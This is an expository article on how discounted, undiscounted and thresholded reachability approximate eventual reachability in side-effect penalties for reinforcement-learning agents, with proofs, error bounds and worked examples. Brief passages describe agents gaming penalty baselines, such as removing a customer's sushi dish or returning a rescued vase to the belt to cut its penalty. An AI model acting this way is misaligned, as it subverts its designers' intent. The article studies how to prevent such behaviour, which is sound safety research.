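# Discounted, undiscounted and thresholded reachability as approximations of eventual reachability

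## What it means for a state to stay reachable, and how a penalty measures it

A situation, or state, is reachable if an agent can still get to it from its current one. This matters to designers because an agent can finish its task and, on the way, make states unreachable that people would have liked to keep available. In the usual example, a robot has to cross a room, and a vase that its instructions do not mention stands on the shortest path. If the robot walks into the vase, the vase breaks and every state with an intact vase becomes unreachable. Walking around the vase takes a few more steps but keeps those states reachable. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses this example to introduce side effects, meaning disruptions to the environment that the task did not require.

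*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) attributes the value of keeping a state reachable to later tasks that nobody has assigned yet, so a state can be worth preserving even if the current task doesn't require it. Someone may want to put flowers in the vase next week, and a robot that has broken the vase can get no reward for that task. Krakovna said in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that in a throwaway environment, with no further tasks to come, it would not matter whether the vase survived.

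A state is reachable if the agent could still bring it about, whether or not it ever does. Let s be the state in which the vase stands on the windowsill with flowers in it. Neither a careful robot nor a careless one that breaks the vase brings s about while crossing the room, but the careful robot could still do so afterwards. A designer who wants the vase kept safe for later wants the agent to keep s reachable, and a penalty for losing reachability has to include a numerical measure of it.

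### Reachability as a number

The standard model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability $p(z|x,a)$ of moving to state $z$ after taking action $a$ in state $x$. The next state depends only on the current state and action. An MDP normally also has a reward function, which gives the agent a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state.

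Now fix a current state $x$ and a target state $y$, and let the agent follow $\pi$. The hitting time $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps the agent takes to arrive at $y$ for the first time. It is infinite if the agent never arrives, and it is random if the environment or the policy is. Krakovna and colleagues define discounted reachability as

$$R_\gamma(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right], \qquad 0<\gamma<1.$$

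An arrival after $N$ steps scores $\gamma^N$, a failure to arrive scores 0, and reachability is the best average score that any policy can achieve. In a deterministic environment this is just $\gamma$ to the power of the shortest distance. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a state ten steps away has reachability of about 0.904, a state a hundred steps away about 0.366, and a state with no path leading to it exactly 0. (This $\gamma$ is the reachability discount factor. It may differ from the discount factor on the task reward.)

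The same quantity satisfies a recursive equation, which is how an agent would compute it:

$$R_\gamma(y;y)=1, \qquad R_\gamma(x;y)=\gamma \max_a \sum_z p(z|x,a)\,R_\gamma(z;y) \quad \text{for } x\neq y.$$

Suppose the target lies behind a sticky door, and each push opens the door and takes the agent through with probability 1/2. A failed push leaves the agent where it was. Then $R = \gamma(\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 R)$, which gives $R = \gamma/(2-\gamma)$, or about 0.980 at $\gamma = 0.99$. If instead a failed push jams the door permanently, the second term vanishes and $R = \gamma/2 = 0.495$. Discounted reachability therefore combines the chance of arriving with the time it takes.

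Undiscounted reachability keeps only the chance:

$$R_1(x;y) = \max_\pi P\left(N_\pi(x;y)<\infty\right).$$

For the sticky door $R_1 = 1$, because an agent that keeps pushing eventually gets through with probability 1. For the door that jams, $R_1 = 1/2$. The recursive equation still holds at $\gamma = 1$, but it no longer determines $R_1 $ by itself. In a state that the agent can never leave, it reduces to $R = R$, which any number satisfies, whereas with $\gamma < 1$ it reduces to $R = \gamma R$, which forces $R = 0$. Defining $R_1$ as a probability removes the ambiguity. $R_\gamma$ converges to $R_1$ as $\gamma$ approaches 1, but convergence alone does not determine the error at any particular $\gamma$.

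In a deterministic environment, $R_1$ is 1 if $y$ can eventually be reached and 0 otherwise. In a stochastic environment, "$y$ can eventually be reached" is ambiguous. It can mean that the agent has some chance of reaching $y$ ($R_1 > 0$) or that the agent can reach $y$ with probability 1 ($R_1 = 1$). In the example of the door that jams, only the first is true.

### Why the requirement is about possibility

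Philosophers distinguish categorical facts, which concern what is true, from modal facts, which concern what could or must be true. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) apply this distinction to reinforcement learning with the instruction that an agent should always be able to return to its start state. The agent can fully follow this instruction without ever returning, as long as it always could.

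People who verify hardware and software can write such requirements in computation tree logic, which treats the future as a branching tree and lets a formula say whether something holds on some or all of the branches. *Computational Tree Logic (CTL)* (Farzan, 2020), a set of course slides built on textbook pages, gives the formula for "it is always possible to return to the initial state" as ∀□∃◇ start, which means that from every state of every possible run, some continuation eventually reaches the start. Here ∃◇Φ means that Φ "holds potentially", whereas ∀◇Φ would mean that Φ is inevitable.

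Linear temporal logic, whose formulas describe one run at a time, cannot express the requirement. Gordon's Cambridge lecture notes give a short proof. Suppose that it is always possible to reach a state where P holds in system M, but not in system M′, and that every run of M′ is also a run of M. For example, M′ might be M with the only route to P removed. Any linear formula that is true of every run of M is then true of every run of M′. But "can always reach P" is true of M and false of M′, so no linear formula is equivalent to it.

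Ordinary reward functions have much the same problem. The reward $r(s,a)$ depends on the state and action that occur, so the total over a run depends only on that run. Skalse and Abate define a modal reward as a function $R^\Diamond(s,a,\tau)$ that may also depend on the transition function $\tau$, which determines what each action would do in each state. One of their examples gives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for ever entering a state from which the initial state is unreachable.

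Whether a designer can replace such a reward with an ordinary one depends on what it means for a reward to express a task. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), by Abel, Dabney and colleagues, considers three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, and an ordering of trajectories. Skalse and Abate mostly use the ordering of policies, so an ordinary reward expresses a task if expected discounted reward ranks all policies exactly as the task does. They consider it too weak to require only that the right policy rank first, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, and the reward must also correctly rank the imperfect policies that training does find.

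Their Theorem 3 shows that for any modal reward and any one environment, some ordinary reward orders the policies as the modal reward does. But no single ordinary reward does this in all environments unless the modal reward is vacuous, meaning that, despite its dependence on $\tau$, one ordinary reward gives the same ordering under every $\tau$.

For a fixed $\tau$, setting $R(s,a) = R^\Diamond(s,a,\tau)$ proves the positive half, and the negative half follows immediately from the definition of "vacuous". The theorem therefore matters only if the tasks people care about are not vacuous, and a small example shows that reachability is not. An agent starts in a corridor with a room on the left and a room on the right. Under one policy it enters the left room and stands still forever, and under another it does the same in the right room. In building A only the left door opens from the inside,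 and in building B only the right door does. Each policy produces the same sequence of states and actions in both buildings, so any ordinary reward gives it the same total in both and ranks the two policies the same way. But the instruction to remain able to return to the corridor ranks the left policy higher in building A and the right policy higher in building B, so no ordinary reward can match it in both.

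A designer who knows the building could rely on the positive half. Skalse and Abate think that this misses the point of reinforcement learning, because someone would have to list by hand every state from which the start is reachable, and the method is meant to work in unmapped environments. They propose letting the reward depend on values that the agent itself estimates. In a sketch that they did not implement, the agent learns, alongside its main task, the best value it could obtain from each state if entering the start state gave a reward of 1, with a discount factor very close to 1. The main task then gives no reward for moving into a state where that value is 0. For a different instruction, to avoid states from which the agent could *quickly* enter an unsafe state, they suggest a discount factor of 0.7. The choice of discount factor thus helps determine whether the reward is about reaching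 a state eventually or reaching it quickly.

### From the requirement to a penalty

Earlier work on safe exploration imposed reachability as a constraint. As Krakovna and colleagues describe these methods, the agent does not take an action that makes the reachability of its starting state too low. The trouble is that some tasks call for irreversible actions. Nobody can make an omelette without breaking eggs, and an agent under a strict constraint would refuse to make one however large the reward. Krakovna and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from the task reward, so that at each step the agent receives

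$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $s'_{t+1}$ is a baseline state, $d$ measures how far the agent's new state deviates from it, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable $\beta$, the penalty outweighs the few steps the robot saves by walking through the vase but not the much larger reward for the omelette. There is no principled way to find that $\beta$. Krakovna suggested on AXRP starting with $\beta$ so high that the agent does nothing, then lowering it until the agent does something useful, a method she called ad hoc.

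The designer can choose the baseline separately from the measure of deviation. The starting state is one possible baseline. It works well where the agent is the only source of change, but elsewhere it also penalizes the agent for changes it didn't cause. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a customer in a sushi restaurant is about to eat a dish from a conveyor belt. Once the customer eats it, states in which the dish is uneaten become unreachable, so an agent penalized for this loss has a reason to take the dish away first.

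The inaction baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing from the beginning. The customer eats the dish in that scenario too, so the agent incurs no penalty. But if the agent's task is to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, the vase is broken in the baseline, so the agent can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt after collecting the reward for the rescue. To prevent this, *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing in place of its last action. After the rescue, this baseline includes the intact vase.

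The stepwise version can miss delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole after that step, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the breakage. Both papers address this by simulating what would follow if the agent did nothing from then on, starting from the current state and from the baseline state, and comparing the two futures. In their later paper, Krakovna and colleagues found that this still gives an agent that opens the front door to go shopping no incentive to close it again, even if the wind will then knock over a vase inside. They recommend going back to inaction from the start of the episode. Krakovna told AXRP that she found none of the current baselines satisfying. The choice of baseline is largely independent of how to measure reachability, since one can hold the baseline fixed and vary the measure.

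The simplest measure of deviation is unreachability, $d_{UR}(s_t;s'_t) = 1 - R(s_t;s'_t)$, the difficulty of getting from the current state back to the baseline. With $R_1$, in a deterministic environment, it penalizes only irreversible changes. With $R_\gamma$ it also penalizes reversible ones, in proportion to how long they would take to reverse. Either way it reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the baseline is out of reach, so an agent that has broken one vase pays no more for breaking another ninety-nine. Relative reachability avoids this by looking at all states rather than one. It is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline:

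$$d_{RR}(c;b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{y} \max\left(R(b;y) - R(c;y),\,0\right),$$

where $c$ is the current state, $b$ is the baseline, and $y$ runs over all $n$ states of the environment. Each further broken vase removes further states, and the penalty grows.

Turner and colleagues generalize from reaching states to earning rewards. The attainable utility of an auxiliary reward function is the best value the agent could obtain under it from the present state, and their penalty measures how much an action changes these values. In their original version, the penalty for action $a$ in state $s$ is the sum of $\lvert Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\rvert$ over the auxiliary rewards. Here $Q_i(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursuing auxiliary reward $i$ as well as possible, and $\varnothing$ is the action of doing nothing. The auxiliary rewards need not reflect what the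 designer wants, and in their experiments Turner and colleagues generated them at random.

Relative reachability and attainable utility are both instances of what Krakovna and colleagues call value-difference measures:

$$d_{VD}(s_t;s'_t) = \sum_x w_x\, f\left(V_x(s'_t) - V_x(s_t)\right).$$

Here $x$ indexes the sources of value, $V_x(s)$ is the value of state $s$ according to source $x$, and $w_x$ is the weight on that source. For relative reachability, the sources are the states, $V_x(s)$ is $R(s;x)$, and each weight is $1/n$. For attainable utility, the sources are the auxiliary rewards. The two are the same, apart from $f$, if there is one auxiliary reward per state, worth 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, and the agent can collect it only once per episode.

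The function $f$ summarizes each difference. The truncated difference, $f(d) = \max(d,0)$, counts losses and ignores gains. The absolute difference, $f(d) = \lvert d\rvert$, counts both. Relative reachability originally used the truncated difference and attainable utility used the absolute one, but a designer can combine either measure with either difference. Turner and colleagues chose the absolute difference for reasons related to whether people can still switch the agent off.

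### Two vases, worked through

In an appendix, Krakovna and colleagues give an example small enough to compute by hand. A room contains two vases, and the agent's goal is to do nothing. One action breaks vase 1, another breaks vase 2, and neither vase can be repaired. This gives four states: both vases intact ($s_1$), only vase 1 broken ($s_2$), only vase 2 broken ($s_3$) and both broken ($s_4$). Suppose the baseline is $s_1$ and the agent breaks vase 1, so the current state is $s_2$.

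| Target state | $R_\gamma$ from baseline $s_1$ | $R_\gamma$ from current state $s_2$ | Truncated difference | Absolute difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $s_1$: both intact | $1$ | $0$ | $1$ | $1$ |
| $s_2$: vase 1 broken | $\gamma$ | $1$ | $0$ | $1-\gamma$ |
| $s_3$: vase 2 broken | $\gamma$ | $0$ | $\gamma$ | $\gamma$ |
| $s_4$: both broken | $\gamma^2$ | $\gamma$ | $0$ | $\gamma-\gamma^2$ |

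Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives the undiscounted case. The agent has lost two states out of four, $s_1$ and $s_3$, so relative reachability is 1/2. With discounting, the loss of $s_1$ still counts in full because $s_1$ is the baseline state, but the loss of $s_3$ counts only $\gamma$ because $s_3$ was one step from the baseline. The penalty is then $(1+\gamma)/4$, which is 0.4975 at $\gamma = 0.99$. Discounting has little effect here because no state in this room is more than two steps from any state that can reach it.

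Breaking vase 1 also brings $s_2$ and $s_4$ one step closer. Only the absolute difference counts this change, which raises its discounted penalty to $(2+\gamma-\gamma^2)/4$, or about 0.5025. Without discounting, both the truncated and absolute differences give 1/2, since $s_2$ and $s_4$ were already reachable.

The truncated penalty and the absolute difference differ even without discounting if the baseline is $s_3$. Suppose vase 2 would have broken anyway, but the agent ended up with vase 1 broken instead. The agent can then reach $s_2$ but not $s_3$, whereas from the baseline it could reach $s_3$ but not $s_2$. The reachability of the other states is unchanged. Krakovna and colleagues compute a truncated penalty of 1/4, with or without discounting. The absolute difference is 1/2.

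### The three choices

A designer who has chosen a baseline and a penalty of this form must still decide how to represent whether a state can eventually be reached.

One choice is whether to discount distant states by using $R_\gamma$ with $\gamma$ below 1 or to ignore distance by using $R_1$.

Another choice is whether to keep the resulting number or use a threshold to turn it into 0 or 1. Thresholded reachability is 1 if $R$ exceeds a cutoff $\theta$ and 0 otherwise, much as the safe-exploration constraints allow or forbid an action. The same choice arises for AI agents that call software tools. *POLAR* (2026), by Kang, Cho and colleagues, gives each action a graded reversibility score and describes grading as a substantial advance over a yes-or-no criterion. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which cites the relative reachability paper, uses reversibility classes.

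The remaining choice is the function $f$, which determines whether the penalty counts only states that have become harder to reach or also those that have become easier to reach.

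## Proofs of how closely discounted reachability follows eventual reachability

Discounted reachability converges to undiscounted reachability as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Krakovna and colleagues prove this in an appendix, as their Proposition 1: for every current state $x$ and every target $y$,

$$\lim_{\gamma\to 1} R_\gamma(x;y) = R_1(x;y).$$

### A short proof

Discounted reachability never exceeds undiscounted reachability. A run that arrives after $N$ steps scores $\gamma^N$, which is at most 1, and a run that never arrives scores 0. So any policy's average score is at most its probability of arriving, which is at most $R_1$. This includes the policy that scores best under discounting.

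For the other direction, let $\pi^*$ be a policy with the highest possible probability of arriving, and pick a small $\epsilon$. There is some number of steps $n$ by which $\pi^*$ has arrived with probability at least $R_1 - \epsilon$. Each of those arrivals scores at least $\gamma^n$. Since $R_\gamma$ is the best score of any policy, it is at least as large as the score of $\pi^*$, and therefore

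$$\gamma^n (R_1 - \epsilon) \;\le\; R_\gamma \;\le\; R_1.$$

Since $n$ does not depend on $\gamma$, $\gamma^n$ approaches 1 as $\gamma$ does, and the left-hand side approaches $R_1 - \epsilon$. Because $\epsilon$ was arbitrary, $R_\gamma$ approaches $R_1$.

This argument requires $\pi^*$ to exist, which it does in a finite MDP. *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Flesch and colleagues, 2019) cites a classical result of Howard and Blackwell that one policy achieves the highest probability of reaching the target from every starting state. This policy is deterministic and stationary, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state. *Maximizing the Probability of Attaining a Target Prior to Extinction* (Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros, 2009) proves a similar result for continuous state spaces, under continuity conditions and provided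 that every run ends either in the target or in a forbidden region. Where no best policy exists, the argument still works with a policy whose probability of reaching the target is within $\epsilon$ of the supremum.

Krakovna and colleagues give a longer proof. They use the best policy for each $\gamma$, which may change as $\gamma$ changes, and they assume at one step that $R_\gamma$ has a limit. The limit does exist, because for any policy $\gamma^N$ cannot fall as $\gamma$ rises, so $R_\gamma$ cannot fall either, and it never exceeds 1.

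They also extend the result to large environments, where an agent may be able to reach only something similar to the target. The agent earns a reward at every step for how similar its current state is to the target, and they show that the discounted version again converges to the undiscounted one. They equate this measure with ordinary reachability when only the exact target counts, but their calculation counts every step after arrival as spent in the target, so the equality holds only if the agent can stay there. If the agent can pass through the target once but not remain, as when the target state has a vase in mid-air, the similarity measure tends to 0 while $R_1$ is 1.

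### Discounting as a chance of stopping

The error is easier to picture if we suppose that the world stops with probability $1-\gamma$ at every step, whatever the agent does. An agent that needs $N$ steps arrives only if the world continues through all of them, which has probability $\gamma^N$. So $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^N]$ is the probability of arriving before the world stops.

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) use this idea in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* to turn a problem with several discount factors into a problem with one. When a state needs a lower discount factor than the rest, they add a small chance of moving from it to a sink, a state that gives no reward and that the agent can never leave.

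Under this reading, $R_\gamma$ is the *undiscounted* reachability of the target in the same environment with an added chance $1-\gamma$ of a fatal accident at each step. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the accident occurs after 100 steps on average. It barely affects whether the agent reaches a target three steps away, but it is the main obstacle to reaching one a thousand steps away.

### A bound on the error

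The proof of the limit gives no rate, but a small change to it does. Follow $\pi^*$ and compare the scores run by run. A run that never arrives scores 0 both with and without discounting, so it contributes no error. A run that arrives after $N$ steps scores 1 without discounting and $\gamma^N$ with it, and

$$1-\gamma^N = (1-\gamma)(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{N-1}) \le (1-\gamma)N.$$

Averaging over runs gives

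$$R_1 - R_\gamma \;\le\; (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[N_{\pi^*}\,;\,N_{\pi^*}<\infty\right].$$

The expectation is the hitting time of $\pi^*$ averaged over all runs, counting runs that never reach the target as 0. The bound holds for every policy that is optimal for $R_1$, so one may use the fastest.

The two doors from the previous section show how tight this bound is. The sticky door opens on half of all pushes, so the expected time is two steps. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the bound is therefore 0.02, and the true error is 0.0198. The other door jams forever after one failed push. Half of the runs arrive, each in one step, so the expectation is 1/2 and the bound is 0.005, which equals the true error.

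In a deterministic environment, the expectation is the shortest distance. A shortest path through $n$ states has at most $n-1$ steps, so setting $1-\gamma = \epsilon/(n-1)$ keeps the error to at most $\epsilon$. In a deterministic gridworld with 10,000 states, for example, setting $1-\gamma$ to one in a million guarantees an error of at most 0.01 for every pair of states. A designer needs to know only the size of such an environment to choose $\gamma$, but the choice is much harder when transitions are random.

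### Twenty heads in a row

Suppose that the agent tosses a fair coin until it gets 20 heads in a row, at which point it reaches the target. Any tail sends it back to the beginning. The agent has no other actions and cannot fail permanently, so it reaches the target with probability 1 and $R_1 = 1$.

Let $V_k$ be the discounted reachability of the target after $k$ heads in a row, with $V_{20} = 1$. The recursive equation is $V_k = \gamma(\tfrac12 V_{k+1} + \tfrac12 V_0)$. Solving it, with $a = \gamma/2$, gives

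$$R_\gamma = V_0 = \frac{a^{20}(1-a)}{1-\gamma+a^{21}}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$ this is about 0.00004. It is this small because, under the survival reading, the world lasts only about 100 tosses. About half of them are tails, which start a new attempt, so the agent gets about 50 attempts, each with a chance of success below one in a million.

The expected number of tosses is $2^{21}-2$, or 2,097,150. The bound guarantees an error of at most 0.01 only if $1-\gamma$ is at most 0.01 divided by this number, which is about 5 in a billion. The true error at that discount factor is 0.0099, so the bound is nearly tight here.

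| $\gamma$ | Average number of steps before the world stops | $R_\gamma$ | Lowest $R_\gamma$ consistent with the bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.00004 | 0 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 0.0047 | 0 |
| 0.999999 | 1,000,000 | 0.323 | 0 |
| 0.99999999 | 100,000,000 | 0.9795 | 0.9790 |

Even with a discount factor of 0.999999, a target that the agent is certain to reach can have a discounted reachability of only about one third if reaching it takes long enough. The error relative to eventual reachability depends on how $1/(1-\gamma)$ compares with the time the agent needs.

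This environment has only 21 states, one for each number of heads from 0 to 20, so the number of states no longer limits the time as it does without chance. The smallest nonzero transition probability, $p$, matters as well. Take a finite environment with $n$ states and let the agent follow a deterministic, stationary $\pi^*$. From any state where it still has a chance of arriving, some path reaches the target within $n-1$ steps, and the agent follows that path with probability at least $p^{n-1}$. It therefore succeeds at least that often in every block of $n-1$ steps, and

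$$\mathbb{E}\left[N_{\pi^*}\,;\,N_{\pi^*}<\infty\right] \;\le\; \frac{n-1}{p^{\,n-1}}.$$

For the coin this gives about 21 million, ten times the true figure. Together with the error bound, it implies that $1-\gamma = \epsilon\,p^{n-1}/(n-1)$ is always small enough. So someone who knows $n$ and a lower limit on $p$ can choose a safe $\gamma$ without solving the environment first, though that $\gamma$ may be extremely close to 1.

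### When discounting reverses a ranking

Errors in the size of $R_\gamma$ matter more because discounting can also put policies and states in the wrong order. Suppose an agent can take a risky route, which reaches the target in one step with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it stuck forever, or a safe route, which reaches the target with certainty in 12 steps. The safe route has the higher undiscounted reachability, at 1 against 0.9. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the risky route scores $0.9 \times 0.99 = 0.891$ and the safe route scores $0.99^{12} \approx 0.886$, so an agent that maximizes discounted reachability takes the risky route.

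More generally, reaching the target with certainty in $d$ steps has a higher discounted value than a chance $q$ of reaching it in one step only if $\gamma^{d-1} > q$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a 37% chance in one step scores higher than certainty in 100 steps, and even a 1% chance scores higher than certainty in 460 steps. The same numbers apply when comparing how reachable the target is from two different states.

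In any finite environment, a high enough $\gamma$ prevents such a reversal, but how high it must be depends on the environment. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues again cite Blackwell, who showed that a single deterministic stationary policy is optimal for all discount factors close enough to 1. If the only reward is 1 for reaching the target, that policy also has the highest probability of reaching it.

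One can estimate how close with a quantity from Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*. They define $\varepsilon_{\text{diff}}$ as the smallest difference in arrival probability between an optimal and a suboptimal policy, considering only deterministic stationary policies, and use it to analyse a learning algorithm. It combines neatly with the error bound. A policy that is best under discounting arrives with probability at least $R_\gamma$. If $R_1 - R_\gamma$ is smaller than $\varepsilon_{\text{diff}}$, this probability is too high for any suboptimal policy, so the policy must be optimal for $R_1$ too. It is enough that

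$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[N_{\pi^*}\,;\,N_{\pi^*}<\infty\right] < \varepsilon_{\text{diff}}.$$

In the example of the two routes, the difference is 0.1 and the time is 12 steps, so the ranking is guaranteed to be correct for any $\gamma$ above about 0.9917. It is already correct above about 0.9905.

Policies that are all optimal for $R_1$ can still differ in how likely they are to have arrived by a given deadline. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues study a decision maker with a long but unknown deadline, who prefers one policy to another if it is more likely to have arrived by *every* sufficiently late deadline. Under this criterion, a policy that is optimal for $R_1$ always beats one that is not. Among the optimal policies, however, they give an example showing that solving a related discounted problem does not find the best one for long deadlines, and that the policy with the shortest expected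 time may not be the best either. So even when discounting selects a policy that is optimal for eventual arrival, its way of breaking ties is only one of several reasonable ones.

### Why no discount factor serves every environment

Proposition 1 holds for a fixed environment as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The result fails if $\gamma$ is fixed first and the environment can then vary, which is the situation of a designer who has to choose $\gamma$ before seeing the environment.

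Two states are enough to show this. In the first, the agent waits, and at each step it moves to the target with probability $q$. However small $q$ is, as long as it is positive, the agent eventually arrives, so $R_1 = 1$. But

$$R_\gamma = \frac{\gamma q}{1-\gamma+\gamma q},$$

and for any fixed $\gamma$ below 1 this tends to 0 as $q$ does. The error can therefore be as close to 1 as one likes, whatever $\gamma$ the designer chose.

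Replacing the reward of 1 for the first arrival with another reward does not solve the problem in general if the reward must be chosen without the transition probabilities. Alur and colleagues consider translations that take only the states, the actions and the target, and produce a reward and a discount factor. Their Theorem 1 shows that no such translation for discounted rewards can guarantee that every optimal policy also has the highest probability of reaching the target, even if the reward may depend on the entire history of the run.

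In the proof, an agent chooses between gambling and waiting. Gambling takes it straight to the target with probability $p_1$ and otherwise to a dead end. Waiting takes it to a room from which it moves to the target with some probability at each step.

If the gamble always succeeds and the agent never leaves the waiting room, gambling reaches the target with certainty and waiting never does, so any correct reward must give gambling a higher total, by some margin. If the agent instead leaves the waiting room with a tiny probability per step, the total for waiting hardly changes. This is because discounting makes almost all of the total reward come from the first $t$ steps, for some $t$, and the agent is almost certainly still in the room during those steps. If $p_1$ is then lowered to just below 1, by a small enough amount, gambling still has the higher total, even though waiting now reaches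 the target with certainty and gambling does not.

The effect is large under ordinary discounted reachability. At $\gamma = 0.99$, if the agent leaves the waiting room with probability 1 in 10,000 per step, waiting scores 0.0097, while a gamble with a 1% success rate scores 0.0099 and ranks higher. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.9999 corrects the ranking, but lowering the exit probability to one in a million reverses it again.

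Alur and colleagues show that the translation cannot guarantee even that a nearly optimal policy for the reward is nearly optimal for reaching the target. This holds even if the translation may modify the environment, for example by adding states or chances of stopping, as long as each step of the modified environment uses at most one step of the original. A slight change in transition probabilities changes discounted values only slightly, but it can make the probability of eventually reaching the target jump. In the waiting-room example, an agent that waits reaches the target with probability 1 if the exit probability is positive, however small, and with probability 0 if it is zero. A policy that is optimal in one environment can thus have no chance of reaching the target in another that is almost identical. Alur and colleagues write out the proof for safety, the requirement never to enter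 a bad state, and state the result for reachability as well.

The obstacle in the first theorem comes from discounting, and using the long-run average reward instead of the discounted sum avoids it. If the agent earns 1 at every step after its first visit to the target, a run that reaches the target has a long-run average of 1 however late it arrives. Alur and colleagues prove that this translation preserves optimality for reachability. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) later extended the approach to all requirements in linear temporal logic. Palasamudram and colleagues describe the 2024 method as solving the resulting average-reward problem through a sequence of discounted problems whose discount factors approach 1, so that it doesn't rely on any single discount factor.

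All of these negative results concern a $\gamma$ chosen without knowledge of the transition probabilities. Alur and colleagues also describe earlier methods that work in each environment if $\gamma$ is large enough, but how large it must be depends on the transition probabilities. A later section covers what an agent can learn about unknown transitions from samples.

### Choosing a discount factor for a known model

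If the model is known at least approximately, a designer can calculate a sufficient $\gamma$. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, give a method for models in which each transition probability is known only to lie in some interval and an adversary, called nature, picks the worst values. An ordinary MDP is the special case in which every interval is a single number.

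The algorithm of Bahmani and colleagues computes a lower and an upper estimate of the probability of arriving and stops when the two meet. Without discounting they may never meet, because in a loop that the agent can stay in forever, updating an upper estimate of 1 gives 1 again. This is the ambiguity of $R = R$ from the previous section. The algorithm therefore multiplies the upper estimate by a factor slightly below 1 at each round, which forces it down until it meets the lower one. The answer is never above the true probability, and Bahmani and colleagues want it to be below by at most a fraction $\varepsilon$.

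The recipe has two steps. First pick $n$ such that an optimal policy has arrived by step $n$ with at least $1-\varepsilon/2$ of its total probability of ever arriving. Then pick $\gamma$ such that $\gamma^n \ge 1-\varepsilon/2$. Discounting then costs at most a fraction $\varepsilon/2$ of what has arrived by step $n$, and ignoring later arrivals costs at most another $\varepsilon/2$, so

$$R_\gamma \ge \left(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)^2 R_1 \ge (1-\varepsilon)\,R_1.$$

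This recipe repeats the proof of the limit with explicit numbers. For the 20 heads and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $n$ is about 11.1 million tosses, because all but the unluckiest 0.5% of runs must have time to produce the 20 heads. That makes $1-\gamma$ about $4.5 \times 10^{-10}$, roughly a tenth of what the bound based on the expected time allows. The recipe controls the relative error, which is more useful than the absolute error when $R_1$ is small.

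Bahmani and colleagues concentrate on models they call stable, in which the interval for a possible transition never includes zero. This restriction also rules out the construction behind the impossibility theorem, which relies on making the probability of leaving the waiting room arbitrarily close to zero.

Much more extreme discount factors appear in concurrent stochastic games, the subject of Asadi and Chatterjee (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games*. These are games, not MDPs. Two opponents choose their actions simultaneously at every step, and the next state depends on both. (Shapley introduced the discounted version in 1953 as a game that stops with some probability at each stage, which is the survival reading of $\gamma$.) Asadi and Chatterjee study the long-run average reward, of which reachability is a special case, and approximate it with discounted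 values. The discount factor they need is

$$\lambda = 1 - 2^{-2^{B}},$$

where $B$ grows polynomially with the size of the description of the game. At $B = 5$, $1-\lambda$ is about 0.23 in a billion, which is comparable to the 20 heads. At $B = 6$ it is about $5\times10^{-20}$, and standard double-precision arithmetic rounds $\lambda$ to exactly 1. At $B = 10$ it is below $10^{-308}$.

For a given $p$ and $\epsilon$, the bound above implies that the number of digits needed to write a sufficient $\gamma$ for an MDP grows only in proportion to the number of states. In these games it can grow exponentially, because a near-optimal player may have to take some actions with a doubly exponentially small probability, and an event that rare can take correspondingly long to happen. Asadi and Chatterjee handle these long numbers by writing them as sums and differences of a few powers of two, which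 they can add, multiply and compare exactly.

They also note a numerical problem that affects a single agent just as much. If an approximate solution satisfies the recursive equation to within $\eta$, it is only guaranteed to lie within $\eta/(1-\gamma)$ of the true value. For the 20 heads, where $1-\gamma$ is 5 in a billion, using this bound to guarantee $R_\gamma$ to within 0.01 requires satisfying the equation to within about $5\times10^{-11}$. Moving $\gamma$ closer to 1 reduces the error due to discounting, but the equation must then be solved more precisely to get the same guarantee.

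### What holds at a fixed discount factor

Proposition 1 alone does not give an error estimate for the specific value of $\gamma$ that an agent uses. To estimate the error, a designer also needs information about time, such as the expected hitting time, the longest possible distance in a deterministic environment, or a lower limit on the transition probabilities.

For every $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, $R_\gamma$ is at most $R_1$, so if $R_{0.99}$ is 0.95, for example, the agent has at least a 95% chance of eventually arriving. Also, $R_\gamma$ is 0 exactly when $R_1$ is 0, because any policy with some chance of arriving has a positive score. If "reachable" means only that there is some chance of arriving, an exact calculation at any such $\gamma$ therefore correctly determines whether the goal is reachable.

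A low positive value of $R_\gamma$ is ambiguous. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a score of 0.366 could mean certain arrival after 100 steps or a 37% chance of arriving in one step. Recomputing at $\gamma = 0.999$ distinguishes the two, because the first score rises to about 0.905 and the second stays at about 0.369. But no finite list of discount factors below 1 can distinguish such cases in general, because a state that the agent is certain to reach, but slowly enough, scores close to 0 at all of them. A penalty built from $R_\gamma$ has the same ambiguity, so it can give little weight to losing a state that the agent could certainly have reached, but only after a long time.

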